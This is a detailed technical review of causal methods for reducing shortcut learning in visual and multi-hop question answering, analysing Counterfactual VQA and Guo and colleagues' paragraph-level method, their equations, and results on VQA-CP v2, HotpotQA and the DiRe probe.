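Since no ordinary run gives $Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$, Niu and colleagues build a model in which they can calculate it. The model has three networks, one that reads only the question, one that reads only the image and one that reads both. They give each answer the scores $z_q$, $z_v$ and $z_k$, and a fusion function combines the three. The paper tries two such functions, called SUM and HM (for "harmonic"):

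$$h_{\text{SUM}} = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k), \qquad h_{\text{HM}} = \log \frac{p}{1+p}, \quad p = \sigma(z_q)\,\sigma(z_v)\,\sigma(z_k)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training rewards the right answer separately in the fused score, the question-only score and the image-only score. This pushes the question-only network to learn the shortcut as well as it can.

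Niu and colleagues switch a branch off by replacing its output with a learned constant $b$ (written $c$ in their paper). The constant is the same for every answer because they assume that a model with no information would guess evenly. Accuracy collapsed when they let the constant vary from answer to answer.

They fit $b$ during training by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer distributions under $Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$ and $Z_{q,v,k}$. Only $b$ changes in this step, and the aim is to make the two distributions about equally sharp. With a very large $b$ in the SUM version, for example, the subtracted term is close to zero for every answer, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. But the fit doesn't compare $b$ with anything the model does when it fails to combine the question and the image.

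Here is an invented example with the SUM function and $b = 0$. The picture shows green bananas.

| Answer | $z_q$ | $z_v$ | $z_k$ | Full score | Score from question alone | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Green | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 1.00 |
| White | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3.05 | −1.31 | −1.74 |

Yellow has the highest full score, so a model that ranked answers by it would answer "yellow". But all of that score comes from the question, so nothing remains after the subtraction. Green gains one point from the image and the combined knowledge, so it has the largest TIE and the model answers "green".

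### Why TIE and not NIE

In this example the fused branch alone would also have picked green, so discarding the question-only branch, as RUBi does, would have worked just as well. Discarding it turns out to be a way of estimating the natural indirect effect. Niu and colleagues show this from RUBi's fusion function, $z_k\,\sigma(z_q)$. The NIE switches the question's direct path off in both terms, while the TIE leaves it on in both:

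$$\text{NIE} = z_k\,\sigma(b) - b\,\sigma(b), \qquad \text{TIE} = (z_k - b)\,\sigma(z_q)$$

Since $b$ is the same for every answer, NIE ranks answers in the same order as $z_k$, the output of the main model alone. Learned-Mixin adds $\log\sigma(z_k)$ to a weighted $\log\sigma(z_q)$. When the question's direct path is off, the second term is constant across answers, so the ranking again depends only on $z_k$.

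Suppose the question is "Is this room large or small?" and the main model scores "yes" at 4 and "small" at 3, perhaps because many questions beginning with "is this" have yes-or-no answers. NIE picks "yes". If the question-only branch gives "small" a multiplier of 0.9 and "yes" a multiplier of 0.1, then with $b = 1$ the TIE is 1.8 for "small" and 0.3 for "yes", so TIE picks "small" by using the question's information about what kind of answer is expected. In the paper's example with this question, RUBi favored yes or no, and Counterfactual VQA answered "small".

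This is a good argument for TIE with RUBi's fusion function, but it doesn't apply to SUM. In the banana example, green had 2 points of evidence from the other two branches, and its TIE was 1.00. If yellow had the same 2 points, its TIE would be only $\log\sigma(4) - \log\sigma(2) = 0.11$, because its score was already close to the maximum. When two answers have equal support from the image, SUM ranks the one that the question makes *less* likely higher. HM tends to do the same, but less strongly. Both can therefore counteract useful context as well as bias, and both should do well on a test set where the common answers have changed.

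### Results on VQA-CP v2

Counterfactual VQA, using S-MRL and the SUM function, reached 55.05% on VQA-CP v2, up from the 38.46% that Cadene and colleagues reported for S-MRL. The following figures for the ensemble show where the gain came from. The results for the total score are from *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* (Niu and Zhang, 2021).

| How the ensemble chooses its answer | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
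|---|---|---|
| Total score of all branches | 37.10 | 63.22 |
| Fused branch alone | 48.27 | – |
| Largest TIE | 55.05 | 60.94 |

Discarding the single-input branches adds about 11 points, and subtracting the direct effect adds almost 7 more. With HM, the subtraction adds less than 2 points, from 49.37% to 51.27%. Niu and colleagues improved RUBi from 47.11% to 54.69% by replacing NIE with TIE, which took one extra parameter and a few lines of code. Learned-Mixin's TIE needs a different constant. The best value would have added over 8 points on the test set, but their fitting procedure didn't find it.

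Accuracy losses on VQA v2, where the common answers stay the same between training and test, were small. S-MRL scored 63.10% before any correction, 61.16% with RUBi, and 60.53% with RUBi and TIE. Another image model, UpDn, scored 63.48% by itself and 63.54% with Counterfactual VQA.

However, most of the improvement on VQA-CP v2 came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.85% to 90.61%. Accuracy rose from 12.81% to 21.50% on questions with numerical answers, and from 43.20% to 45.61% on all other questions. On VQA v2, the same method answered only 81.13% of yes-or-no questions correctly. It probably scored higher on VQA-CP v2 because it steers away from the usual answers, which helps when those answers have changed. The two test sets contain different questions, but VQA-CP v2 was designed to be harder, so the model is unlikely to have judged its images so much better. If the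 changed answers did help, part of the 55.05% reflects the design of the test and not better use of the images.

Niu and Zhang write that many methods of this kind assume the test answers are distributed very differently from the training answers, or even in reverse. To address this, they train a new model on a mixture of the correct labels and the TIE predictions. They give the TIE predictions more weight on examples where the total score fits the label much better than TIE does, since this suggests that a shortcut was enough. The new model kept the gain on VQA-CP v2, scoring 55.17%, and avoided the loss on VQA v2, scoring 63.40%.

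### The same scheme for text

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering*, applied the multi-branch design to questions about written passages. They had noticed that a BERT model could answer many multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. On DREAM, a set of three-option questions about dialogues, they measured 61.5% accuracy with the full input and 57.1% without the question. The model could often find the right option by matching its words with the passage.

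One branch of their model receives the full input, and each of the others receives the input with part of it removed. For multiple-choice questions, the removed part is the question. For SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a passage, one branch lacks the question's nouns and names and another lacks its verbs and adverbs. The model multiplies the branches' probabilities during training.

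Yu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the answer at test time. One is the NIE, which again amounts to using the full-input branch alone. The other has the form of a TIE, and a small extra network sets the constant for each example. They tested both on questions altered to mislead a model. One kind of alteration to the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" adds a sentence about somebody else moving to Chicago in 1881.

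Both methods helped, the NIE version usually more. On SQuAD with the smaller BERT model, it raised F1 on the altered questions by 6.6 points on average, against 6.0 for the TIE version. Across four datasets and two model sizes, NIE had the larger average gain in six cases, TIE in one, and they tied in one. The TIE version often did better on the unaltered questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because its constant came from ordinary training data. When they added altered examples to that data, the TIE version improved greatly. The differences are mostly small, but they don't support a general preference for TIE. TIE's theoretical advantage can disappear if the constant fits the test poorly.

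The method also corrects only the shortcuts that have their own branch. On RACE, a set of four-option exam questions, the model answered 41.6% of the questions correctly without the passage, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues treated this shortcut as negligible and gave it no branch.

### Objections to the causal assumptions

Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, criticize Counterfactual VQA for correcting for the question's influence but not the image's. A model can also take a shortcut by naming the most prominent thing in the picture. In one of their examples, the picture shows a woman and a cat, the question is "Is she eating?", and Counterfactual VQA answers "cat" with high confidence. The criticism is correct, since the formula subtracts nothing for the image. Because "cat" doesn't answer a yes-or-no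 question, the example also suggests that the method can lose the context it was meant to keep.

They also object that the graph leaves out the people who made the dataset. An annotator's experience affects both the question she asks and the answer she gives, so it is a confounder. A confounder is a common cause that can make two things correlate even if neither affects the other. This plausibly explains how shortcuts get into the training data, but it is a weaker objection to the effects themselves, which describe how a trained model's output depends on its input. Researchers choose that input, so an annotator's habits can influence the output only through what the model has already learned.

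Their alternative, Possible Worlds VQA, uses a new graph and a new fusion function, and it also subtracts a direct effect. The paper gives two versions of the subtraction. One keeps the image-only branch on in the subtracted term, which removes the image's direct effect as well. The other, given as the rule for choosing answers, turns that branch off. This is the subtraction Niu and colleagues use, and it leaves the image's direct effect in place.

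The method scored higher, with 60.26% on VQA-CP v2 using S-MRL. Its accuracy on numerical questions was 59.13%, compared with 21.50% for Counterfactual VQA. Much of the improvement may come from the fusion function rather than the causal argument. With a third image model, SAN, the new fusion function alone raised accuracy on numerical questions from 12.4% to 37.6%, and the full method raised it to 57.7%.

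Niu and colleagues had already tried a simpler graph with no direct path from the image to the answer. Accuracy with S-MRL and SUM was 54.52%, almost the same as before, so their main result doesn't depend on that path. Removing the path doesn't remove the image shortcut, because the fused network still receives the whole image and question. It can learn a shortcut from either one, and the subtraction will then leave that shortcut in the part counted as reasoning.

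## Direct and indirect effects of paragraphs: the method of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues applied the subtraction, previously used on images, to paragraphs. Earlier ways of reducing disconnected reasoning had also lowered models' scores on the original questions, a drop Guo and colleagues hoped to avoid. More recently, *CausalBridgeQA* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses causal inference to counter models' reliance on a single entity or fact.

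Guo and colleagues first had to decide what the inputs to the causal graph should be, because a HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs of the same kind, whereas a visual question comes with two different inputs, a picture and some words.

### One paragraph against the rest

The solution is to single out each paragraph in turn, so that a question with $n$ paragraphs becomes $n$ cases. In each case, one paragraph is $S$ and the other $n-1$ form the remaining context, $C$. The model has to predict the answer to the question, which is the same in all $n$ cases, and whether $S$ is a supporting fact, which varies between cases. For the Adler question, $S$ is the Obama paragraph in one case, the Adler paragraph in another and a distractor in the other eight.

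The graph for each case has three routes to the output $Y$:

$$(Q,S) \to K_1 \to Y, \qquad (Q,C) \to K_2 \to Y, \qquad (K_1,K_2) \to K \to Y$$

$K_1$ is what the model extracts from the question and $S$, and $K_2$ is what it extracts from the question and $C$. Each can affect the output directly, and they can also affect it jointly through $K$, the knowledge that comes from combining them. Guo and colleagues count the two direct routes as shortcuts and the route through $K$ as multi-hop reasoning.

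The question feeds into both $K_1$ and $K_2$, so unlike in Counterfactual VQA, it has no path of its own. A shortcut that needs only the question, such as copying 2008 from it, could therefore act through either direct path.

### What the direct routes mean

Suppose $S$ is the Obama paragraph. The direct route from $K_1$ is the date-range shortcut, which lets the model answer 2008 and mark the paragraph as supporting.

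The direct route from $K_2$ is stranger, because the model has to judge the Obama paragraph after reading only the other nine. It can do so by elimination. The question asks for the end of a period, and none of the nine mentions one, so the answer must be in the unread paragraph. This works only because HotpotQA's distractor setting guarantees that the answer is somewhere in the text, which someone searching Wikipedia could not assume.

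Treating $K_2$ as a shortcut is less convincing when $S$ is a distractor. Suppose $S$ is about another senator. The remaining context $C$ then includes both the Adler and Obama paragraphs. A model could learn from the first that the candidate was Obama, find his dates in the second, and conclude that it doesn't need $S$. This is proper multi-hop reasoning, but in the graph it goes through $K_2$ and counts as a shortcut. It also isn't disconnected reasoning by Trivedi and colleagues' definition, which requires that no part of the text hold all the supporting facts. When two of the ten paragraphs are supporting, $C$ holds both in eight cases out of ten. Guo and colleagues say that in each case they are concerned with disconnected reasoning about $S$, not $C$, but that doesn't change what $K_2$ contains.

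### Three runs and a constant

The method can use any multi-hop model and needs the model's output under four conditions. Let $F(q,s,c)$ be the scores the model outputs for question $q$, paragraph $s$ and remaining context $c$.

| What affects the output | Notation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ only | $Y_{k_1,k_2^*,k^*}$ | $F(q,s,c^*)$ |
| $K_2$ only | $Y_{k_1^*,k_2,k^*}$ | $F(q,s^*,c)$ |
| $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K$ | $Y_{k_1,k_2,k}$ | $F(q,s,c)$ |
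| $K_1$ and $K_2$, but not $K$ | $Y_{k_1,k_2,k^*}$ | $b$ |

For the swapped run, $F(q,s,c^*)$, Guo and colleagues keep $S$ and replace the other paragraphs with the remaining context of another question in the same training batch. The Obama paragraph might end up among paragraphs about a football club and a film, which contain no evidence that Obama is the right candidate.

For the corrupted run, $F(q,s^*,c)$, Guo and colleagues keep the other paragraphs and corrupt $S$. They pick 15% of its tokens at random, replace 80% of those with other random tokens, replace 10% with a mask symbol and leave 10% alone. In the paper's illustration, the corrupted text states that Obama has served in "the U.S. School". They do this to prevent elimination, though about 86% of the paragraph's tokens stay unchanged. They credit the idea to Jiang and Bansal's adversarial examples, but Jiang and Bansal left the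 paragraph intact and added decoys beside it.

The full run, $F(q,s,c)$, is simply the model reading everything.

No choice of text produces the fourth condition, in which the model has both $K_1$ and $K_2$ but doesn't combine them. In the earlier table of invented probabilities for the Adler question, the missing 0.4 had the same problem. Like Niu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues assume that the model would guess, and they represent the guess by the learned constant $b$. The total indirect effect is then

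$$\text{TIE} = Y_{k_1,k_2,k} - Y_{k_1,k_2,k^*} = F(q,s,c) - b$$

In Counterfactual VQA, $b$ had to be the same number for every answer. In the main version of this method, $b$ is a list with one number for each position in the text where an answer could start or end, two for whether a paragraph is supporting, and four for the type of answer. A second version uses a single number for each task. In both versions, $b$ is the same for every question.

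### The training equation

During training the model doesn't predict from the full run alone. It adds the scores from all three runs, subtracts $b$, and fits the result to the correct label:

$$Y \leftarrow F(q,s,c^*) + F(q,s^*,c) + F(q,s,c) - b$$

Five losses use the sum. They cover the start of the answer, its end, the supporting sentences, the supporting paragraphs and the type of answer (yes, no, a span of text or an entity). Each is a cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. A weight $\lambda$ scales the sentence loss. A sixth loss, for predicting entities, uses the model's ordinary output. All six losses come from HGN, an earlier multi-hop model that represents the text as a graph.

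The calculation is simple for supporting paragraphs, because each case concerns its own $S$. It is harder for answers, because the model scores every token as a possible start or end. A token in the Obama paragraph gets its incomplete scores from the two runs in which that paragraph is $S$. Guo and colleagues do this for every paragraph and join the scores into one list covering the whole text. A token's swapped score therefore comes from a run in which the model reads the token's paragraph among unrelated ones, which is close to what the single-paragraph model of Min and colleagues did. Its corrupted score comes from a run in which its own paragraph is the damaged one.

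For the type of answer, which belongs to no particular paragraph, they add up the outputs of all the swapped runs and all the corrupted runs. With five paragraphs, the sum would contain ten incomplete outputs and one full output, so the incomplete ones could easily dominate.

Taken literally, this procedure needs $2n+1$ runs for each question, since the full run is the same in every case. Guo and colleagues describe the extra computation in training as small, and they first cut each text down to its most relevant paragraphs, but five paragraphs would still require eleven runs instead of one. At test time, the model reads the text only once and uses $F(q,s,c) - b$.

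### Following one paragraph through

The numbers below are invented scores for whether $S$ is a supporting fact, with positive numbers in favor. The paper uses separate scores for "supporting" and "not supporting". Each number here is the first minus the second, and so is $b$, which is set to 0.5. The second row is for a case where one of the distractors is about another senator and gives his dates.

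| Paragraph used as $S$ | Swapped run | Corrupted run | Full run | Sum minus $b$ (training) | Full run minus $b$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Another senator | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Both paragraphs get 2.0 in the swapped run because both contain a date range and nothing there distinguishes the two senators. The corrupted run gives the Obama paragraph a little support by elimination. It counts slightly against the other senator, since the rest of the text already has a date range.

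A score of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.97. The Obama paragraph is supporting, so the target is 1 and the error is only 0.03. If the model had trained on the full run minus $b$, the probability would have been 0.73 and the error 0.27. The error determines how strongly training adjusts the full run's score, so adding the incomplete runs makes the adjustment about nine times weaker, because the shortcut already explains this example.

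The other senator shows the opposite effect and is the best case for the method. The target is 0 and the sum gives a probability of 0.82, so the error is 0.82, compared with an error of 0.5 for the full run minus $b$. Training therefore pushes the full run's score down harder. To bring the sum to −3.5 without any change in the other runs, the full run's score would have to fall from 0.5 to −4.5. That could happen only if the model used information that the swapped run lacks, such as the fact that Adler worked for Obama.

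At test time the Obama paragraph scores 1.0, which leans towards the right answer, and the other senator's paragraph scores 0.0, which favours no answer. The effect of $b$ is also relatively larger than in training, because it now subtracts 0.5 from a total of 1.5 instead of 4.0.

### What the subtraction does at test time

Guo and colleagues subtract a term that is independent of the question, whereas Counterfactual VQA subtracts one that depends on it and so removes a different bias for each question.

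In the version with a single number per task, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking, because the model takes the same amount from every candidate's score. It also doesn't affect training if the model turns scores into probabilities with softmax, as is usual, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Counterfactual VQA has the same problem when its subtracted term is equal for all answers.

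The list version can change the ranking, but only by making the same adjustment for every question. It can make the model less likely to start an answer at the fiftieth token of any text, or raise the score any paragraph needs to count as supporting. Neither change could remove the date-range shortcut from the Adler question without affecting other questions.

Guo and colleagues discard the two incomplete runs after training, which in that respect makes their method more like *RUBi* than Counterfactual VQA. Following Counterfactual VQA more closely would have meant using those runs at test time, since their outputs are what the model can predict from a paragraph without combining it with the rest. If the method does reduce shortcuts, it probably does so mostly through the effect of training on $F$.

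### Why training might discourage shortcuts

Adding scores before a softmax is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. Apart from $b$, the training equation is therefore a product of experts, the technique that Clark and colleagues used in their simplest method. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, developed it at about the same time and showed why it should work. Let $m_k$ be the probability that the main model gives to label $k$, and $p_k$ the probability after multiplying by the predictions of a shortcut model. The gradient that updates the main model on one example is

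$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_k (\delta_k - p_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log m_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the shortcut model is certain of the correct label, $p_k$ equals $\delta_k$ for every label, the gradient is zero, and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the shortcut model has no idea and spreads its probability evenly, $p_k$ equals $m_k$, and the main model learns as usual. Its training thus concentrates on the examples that the shortcut cannot solve.

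This worked well in one of their experiments, on checking claims against evidence, where the shortcut model received only the claim. On a test set designed so that the claim alone does not reveal the answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 56.49% with ordinary training to 66.25%, while its accuracy on the ordinary development set stayed about the same. They also allowed for several shortcut models by multiplying all the predictions together. Guo and colleagues' equation, with its two incomplete runs, has the same form.

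The argument depends, however, on the shortcut model and the main model being distinct. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both together, but kept the shortcut model's own loss from changing any shared parameters so that the main model wouldn't learn the bias too. Cadene and colleagues did the same in *RUBi*, where the two models shared a question encoder. The question-only loss updated the rest of the question-only branch but not the encoder, which the main loss still updated. Niu and colleagues gave each shortcut its own branch.

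### One network in three roles

In Guo and colleagues' method, the shortcut models and the main model are the same network. The appendix describes one encoder and one classifier, which produce all three outputs from three versions of the text. The paper describes no step that would stop the loss from updating the network through the runs on incomplete text, though the code Guo and colleagues released might contain one.

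Call the three scores $z_1$ (swapped), $z_2$ (corrupted) and $z_3$ (full), as in the supporting-paragraph example. The loss depends only on their sum, so it pushes all of them equally. With $p$ as the predicted probability and $y$ as the target,

$$\nabla_\theta L = (p - y)\,(\nabla_\theta z_1 + \nabla_\theta z_2 + \nabla_\theta z_3)$$

As Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe, the factor $p - y$ shrinks when the sum is already right. But the $\nabla_\theta z_1$ term trains the network to predict the label from the swapped text, which it can only do by using a shortcut. This term has its full effect early in training, when the scores don't yet mean much and the error is large. If date ranges usually revealed the answer in a dataset, the network would learn to rely on them. The same parameters then process the full text, which contains the same date range.

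The opposite failure is also possible, because the incomplete runs have no loss of their own, unlike the question-only branch in Counterfactual VQA. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ stayed at zero, the equation would reduce to ordinary training with a constant subtracted, and $z_3$ would contain the shortcuts along with everything else. More generally, a total of 4 fits the label equally well whether the full run supplies all of it or none, so how the total is divided among the runs depends on what the network learns easily.

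Other researchers treat incomplete texts differently. Trivedi and colleagues label them insufficient and leave out the answer label, so training never rewards a lucky guess. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, penalize the guess directly. Some of their incomplete texts combine a supporting paragraph with an irrelevant one, much like the swapped run. They considered training the model to be unsure on such texts, but found that this also lowered its confidence when the evidence was complete. Instead they put two predictors on top of one encoder. One learns to answer from the incomplete texts, which makes it deliberately biased. The other gives the actual answers, and the loss pushes its predictions on those texts away from the biased predictor's, though the encoder may still pick up shortcuts.

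Guo and colleagues explain briefly that they expect the training equation to make the model "disentangle" the two direct effects from the multi-hop effect. When discussing their results, they say that their approach "punishes" cases in which only one supporting fact is present. But the equation does not punish these cases in the ordinary sense. When $S$ is a supporting paragraph among unrelated ones, the label is still "supporting", and confidently predicting that label lowers the loss.

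The method could still work if the network learned to behave differently in each of its roles. Paragraphs about a football club are easy to recognize as irrelevant to a question about a presidential candidate, so the network might use the date-range shortcut when the context is obviously unrelated and look for a connection otherwise. The full run would then supply only what the shortcut couldn't, as in the best case above. The loss allows this solution, but it equally allows one in which the network uses the shortcut everywhere. Even with the better solution, we wouldn't learn much about how the model behaves when a supporting paragraph is missing from an otherwise relevant text, as in the DiRe probe.

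One of the paper's experiments bears on this because it adds the incomplete runs one at a time. With BERT as the model, the DiRe score for answers was 47.5 under ordinary training. It rose to 50.2 with the swapped run alone and to 48.8 with the corrupted run alone, but fell to 45.5 with both. Answer F1 on the full text stayed between 74.0 and 74.6. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can always exploit another shortcut if only one is blocked. That would explain why the score didn't fall with a single run, but not why it rose. The score would be expected to rise if training on incomplete texts teaches the network to answer from them, but then it should have risen further with both runs, and it fell. The differences are small and the paper gives no spread across repeated training runs, so some of them may be noise.

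A more direct test would be to repeat the training with the gradient blocked through the two incomplete runs, so that they still affected the error but the network's weights were updated only through the complete run. If the DiRe score fell further, sharing the network would have been weakening the method. If it rose, the benefit would have come from training on the altered texts, not from subtracting direct effects.

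## What the experiments with this method found

Guo and colleagues tested their method on four models from 2018 and 2019. BERT and XLNet had simple classifiers on top, while DFGN and HGN combine the base version of BERT with a graph that links parts of the text. They trained each model with and without the method, then scored both versions on the HotpotQA development questions and the DiRe probe.

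These are the main results for BERT:

| Score for BERT | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| DiRe score for answer F1 | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| Supporting-sentence F1 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| DiRe score for supporting-sentence F1 | 64.1 | 54.6 |
| Supporting-paragraph exact match | 86.1 | 87.9 |
| DiRe score for supporting-paragraph exact match | 17.3 | 3.7 |

BERT kept nearly all of its accuracy on the full texts, which earlier methods had failed to do. The DiRe scores fell a lot for evidence but by only 2 points for answers.

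The most consistent result is the one for exact match on paragraphs. This DiRe score also fell from 14.5 to 6.9 for XLNet, from 19.5 to 6.2 for DFGN and from 16.9 to 6.4 for HGN, while all four models got better at finding both paragraphs in the full text. The results for answers were much less consistent. XLNet's DiRe score for answer F1 hardly moved (50.3 to 49.8). HGN's fell from 47.0 to 41.1, but its ordinary answer F1 also fell, from 73.3 to 70.9. DFGN's rose from 44.5 to 48.3. (DFGN's answers seem to improve under exact match, where the DiRe score goes from 44.5 to 35.9. But that 44.5 is identical to the F1 figure and is probably a misprint.)

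The steep fall in exact match is hard to interpret. To score on the probe, a model's two runs must together select both supporting paragraphs and nothing else. A model might fail for the hoped-for reason, that it no longer selects the Obama paragraph when the Adler paragraph is missing. It might also select both but add a distractor in one of the runs, as a disconnected model could easily do by selecting a substitute for the missing paragraph. F1 can't always separate these cases either, because selecting one supporting paragraph alone gives an F1 of 0.67, and so does selecting both along with two distractors. With the method, BERT's DiRe score for paragraph F1 was 67.5, so either behavior could be common.

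### The original score minus the DiRe score

Guo and colleagues subtract the DiRe score from the original score and call the difference true multi-hop reasoning. If $f_i$ is a model's score on question $i$ with the full text and $g_i$ its score on the probe, the DiRe score averages the lower of the two, so the difference is

$$\text{original} - \text{DiRe} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\; f_i - g_i)$$

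This is the average benefit of having the whole text at once. Recomputing it from the published F1 scores gives the following, with the value before the method on the left of each arrow:

| Model | Answers | Supporting paragraphs | Supporting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 26.7 → 28.5 | 20.2 → 27.9 | 19.7 → 28.2 |
| XLNet | 25.9 → 26.1 | 21.5 → 22.5 | 21.8 → 23.0 |
| DFGN | 27.2 → 25.0 | 20.6 → 24.0 | 19.8 → 23.8 |
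| HGN | 26.3 → 29.8 | 23.7 → 25.8 | 22.4 → 25.4 |

BERT gains about 8 points on each kind of evidence, and the other models gain between 1 and 4. The gains on answers are small, and DFGN gets worse there.

The paper's abstract reports that the method adds 5.8 points on supporting sentences through true multi-hop reasoning. That number matches the gap between BERT with the method (28.2) and HGN without it (22.4), so it mixes the effect of the method with the difference between two models. The more natural comparison, BERT with and without the method, gives a larger gain of 8.5 points (from 19.7 to 28.2). HGN gains 3.0 points with the method. The paper's chart of this measure has the same problem, because it shows BERT with the method beside BERT, DFGN and HGN without it, and so leaves out DFGN's decline on answers.

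A higher value also doesn't mean that a model has become better at the task. With the method, BERT was slightly worse at finding supporting sentences, and its value rose by 8.5 only because its score on the probe fell by 9.5. That score may have fallen because BERT stopped guessing, but it would also have fallen if BERT had become worse at reading incomplete texts.

The measure also works poorly as an estimate of how much a model reasons. For BERT without the method, it gives 20.2 points on paragraphs under F1 and 68.8 under exact match, from the same predictions. When the model has to get both the answer and the paragraphs right, the measure gives 34.5 under F1, more than for either task alone. A disconnected model loses more points under stricter grading, and the measure counts that loss as reasoning. It is safer to use the measure only to compare models on the same metric.

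Even then, the score depends on the setup. Trivedi and colleagues had attributed 17.5 points of XLNet's answer F1 to connected reasoning, while the XLNet of Guo and colleagues gets 25.9 before they apply their method. Guo and colleagues' XLNet read only the most relevant paragraphs of each text, and Trivedi and colleagues averaged their estimate over three versions of the model, two of them fine-tuned on a little of the probe data. Both differences may explain some of the 8.4-point gap, which is more than twice the largest gain the method produced on answers.

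### Losses on a second dataset

In the appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the experiment on 2WikiMultihopQA, a 2020 dataset whose questions take two or four hops. They built the probe for this dataset themselves and did not test XLNet on it. All scores below are F1.

| Model and task | Original score | DiRe score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, answers | 59.7 → 58.9 | 11.6 → 9.8 |
| BERT, supporting sentences | 83.1 → 74.4 | 42.4 → 22.7 |
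| DFGN, answers | 55.6 → 49.6 | 9.3 → 8.0 |
| DFGN, supporting sentences | 83.6 → 84.7 | 43.0 → 42.8 |
| HGN, answers | 60.3 → 57.7 | 11.6 → 9.7 |
| HGN, supporting sentences | 85.2 → 85.9 | 43.1 → 43.0 |

All three models answered less accurately with the method. The paper describes performance on the original questions as comparable, which is hard to accept when BERT lost 8.7 points on supporting sentences and DFGN lost 6.0 on answers. The DiRe score for sentences fell sharply for BERT but barely changed for DFGN and HGN.

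BERT's sentences also show that the difference between the two scores can be misleading. The difference rises from 40.7 to 51.7, a bigger gain than any in the HotpotQA table, even though the model has become much worse at finding the sentences.

The DiRe scores for answers are suspiciously low. *MuSiQue* reports that a model reading a single paragraph scored 60.1 F1 on this dataset, and that a model trained on a probe of this kind reached 63.4 by disconnected reasoning. BERT's 11.6 isn't directly comparable, since BERT was smaller and wasn't trained on the probe. But the same differences apply on HotpotQA, and there the scores were much closer, at 68.8 for the trained model and 47.5 for BERT. Perhaps BERT handled a missing paragraph unusually badly here, or perhaps the new probe differed from the one in *MuSiQue*. Either way, the dataset had many shortcuts that the 11.6 doesn't reflect.

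### How much could be chance

HotpotQA's development set has 7,405 questions, according to *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024). The standard error of an average score is therefore at most $0.5/\sqrt{7405}$, or about 0.6 points. Even the 2-point fall in BERT's DiRe score for answers would be somewhat surprising if it came only from the choice of questions.

Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. Two copies of a model trained on the same data can end up different because they start from different random numbers or see the examples in a different order. Guo and colleagues report one figure for each score without saying how many runs it represents. The conference's checklist asks about exactly this, but they left the item blank. (They also left blank the item asking whether they had run any experiments, so the omission may not mean much.)

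Other work suggests this variation can be large. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five random seeds and found that accuracy on one task had a standard deviation of more than 4 points (a variance of 18.22). Scores on HotpotQA may well vary less. But *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT and found that copies with similar scores on the ordinary test could generalize very differently to other kinds of input. A text with a missing paragraph is another kind of input for a model trained on full texts, so DiRe scores could vary between runs even if the original scores didn't.

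The fall in exact match on paragraphs is large and consistent across the four models, so it is probably not due to chance. Chance could explain BERT's 1.8-point gain on answers and DFGN's 2.2-point loss.

A replication would help, but none seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Causal Walk* (2024), which uses a different causal method to check claims against several pieces of evidence, cites the paper as related work. Jiang and colleagues also cite it. *Bridging logical gaps*, a press release from Higher Education Press about their system, reports substantial gains in supporting-fact F1 on HotpotQA but doesn't mention the DiRe score, and a model could achieve such gains by using shortcuts better. Outside question answering, *FactCG* (2025) adapts the probe to models that check claims against documents, by comparing texts that contain all the necessary sentences with texts that don't.

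### Familiarity with incomplete texts

Even if the results replicate, the lower DiRe scores may partly reflect what the model learned about altered texts rather than a change in how it processes full ones. The method trains the model on texts much like those in the probe, because the corrupted run sometimes damages a supporting paragraph and the swapped run sometimes leaves one supporting paragraph without the other. The models without the method were trained only on ordinary texts.

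The experiment with one incomplete run at a time somewhat supports this explanation. The corrupted run alone lowered BERT's DiRe score for paragraph F1 from 73.9 to 68.2, close to the 67.5 it reached with both runs. The sentence score fell from 64.1 to 57.7 with the corrupted run alone and to 54.6 with both. The swapped run alone lowered the paragraph and sentence scores by only 0.4 and 2.2. Familiarity would produce this pattern, because the corrupted run keeps the question's own distractors and so looks more like the probe. The explanation that Guo and colleagues prefer would also fit the pattern if BERT had been finding evidence mostly by elimination, which the corrupted run is meant to prevent. Unlike the paragraph and sentence scores, the DiRe score for answers rose with either run alone.

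Familiarity alone should raise the scores. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the probe with labels that rewarded it for finding whatever evidence remained, and it reached 91.2 F1 on paragraphs and 75.7 on sentences. The XLNet of Guo and colleagues, without probe training, scored 75.0 and 64.8, though the setups differ in other ways. In Guo and colleagues' own method, the labels on the incomplete runs also reward finding the evidence. For familiarity to lower the scores, the network would have to learn something more specific, such as giving low scores when a text looks damaged and relying on the full run to make up the total. The training equation allows this.

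Models can learn to detect alterations. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether a set of passages is sufficient to answer a question. Removing a passage is easy to detect without reasoning. A classifier using only features such as word overlap and length ranked the complete set above one with a missing hop 92% of the time.

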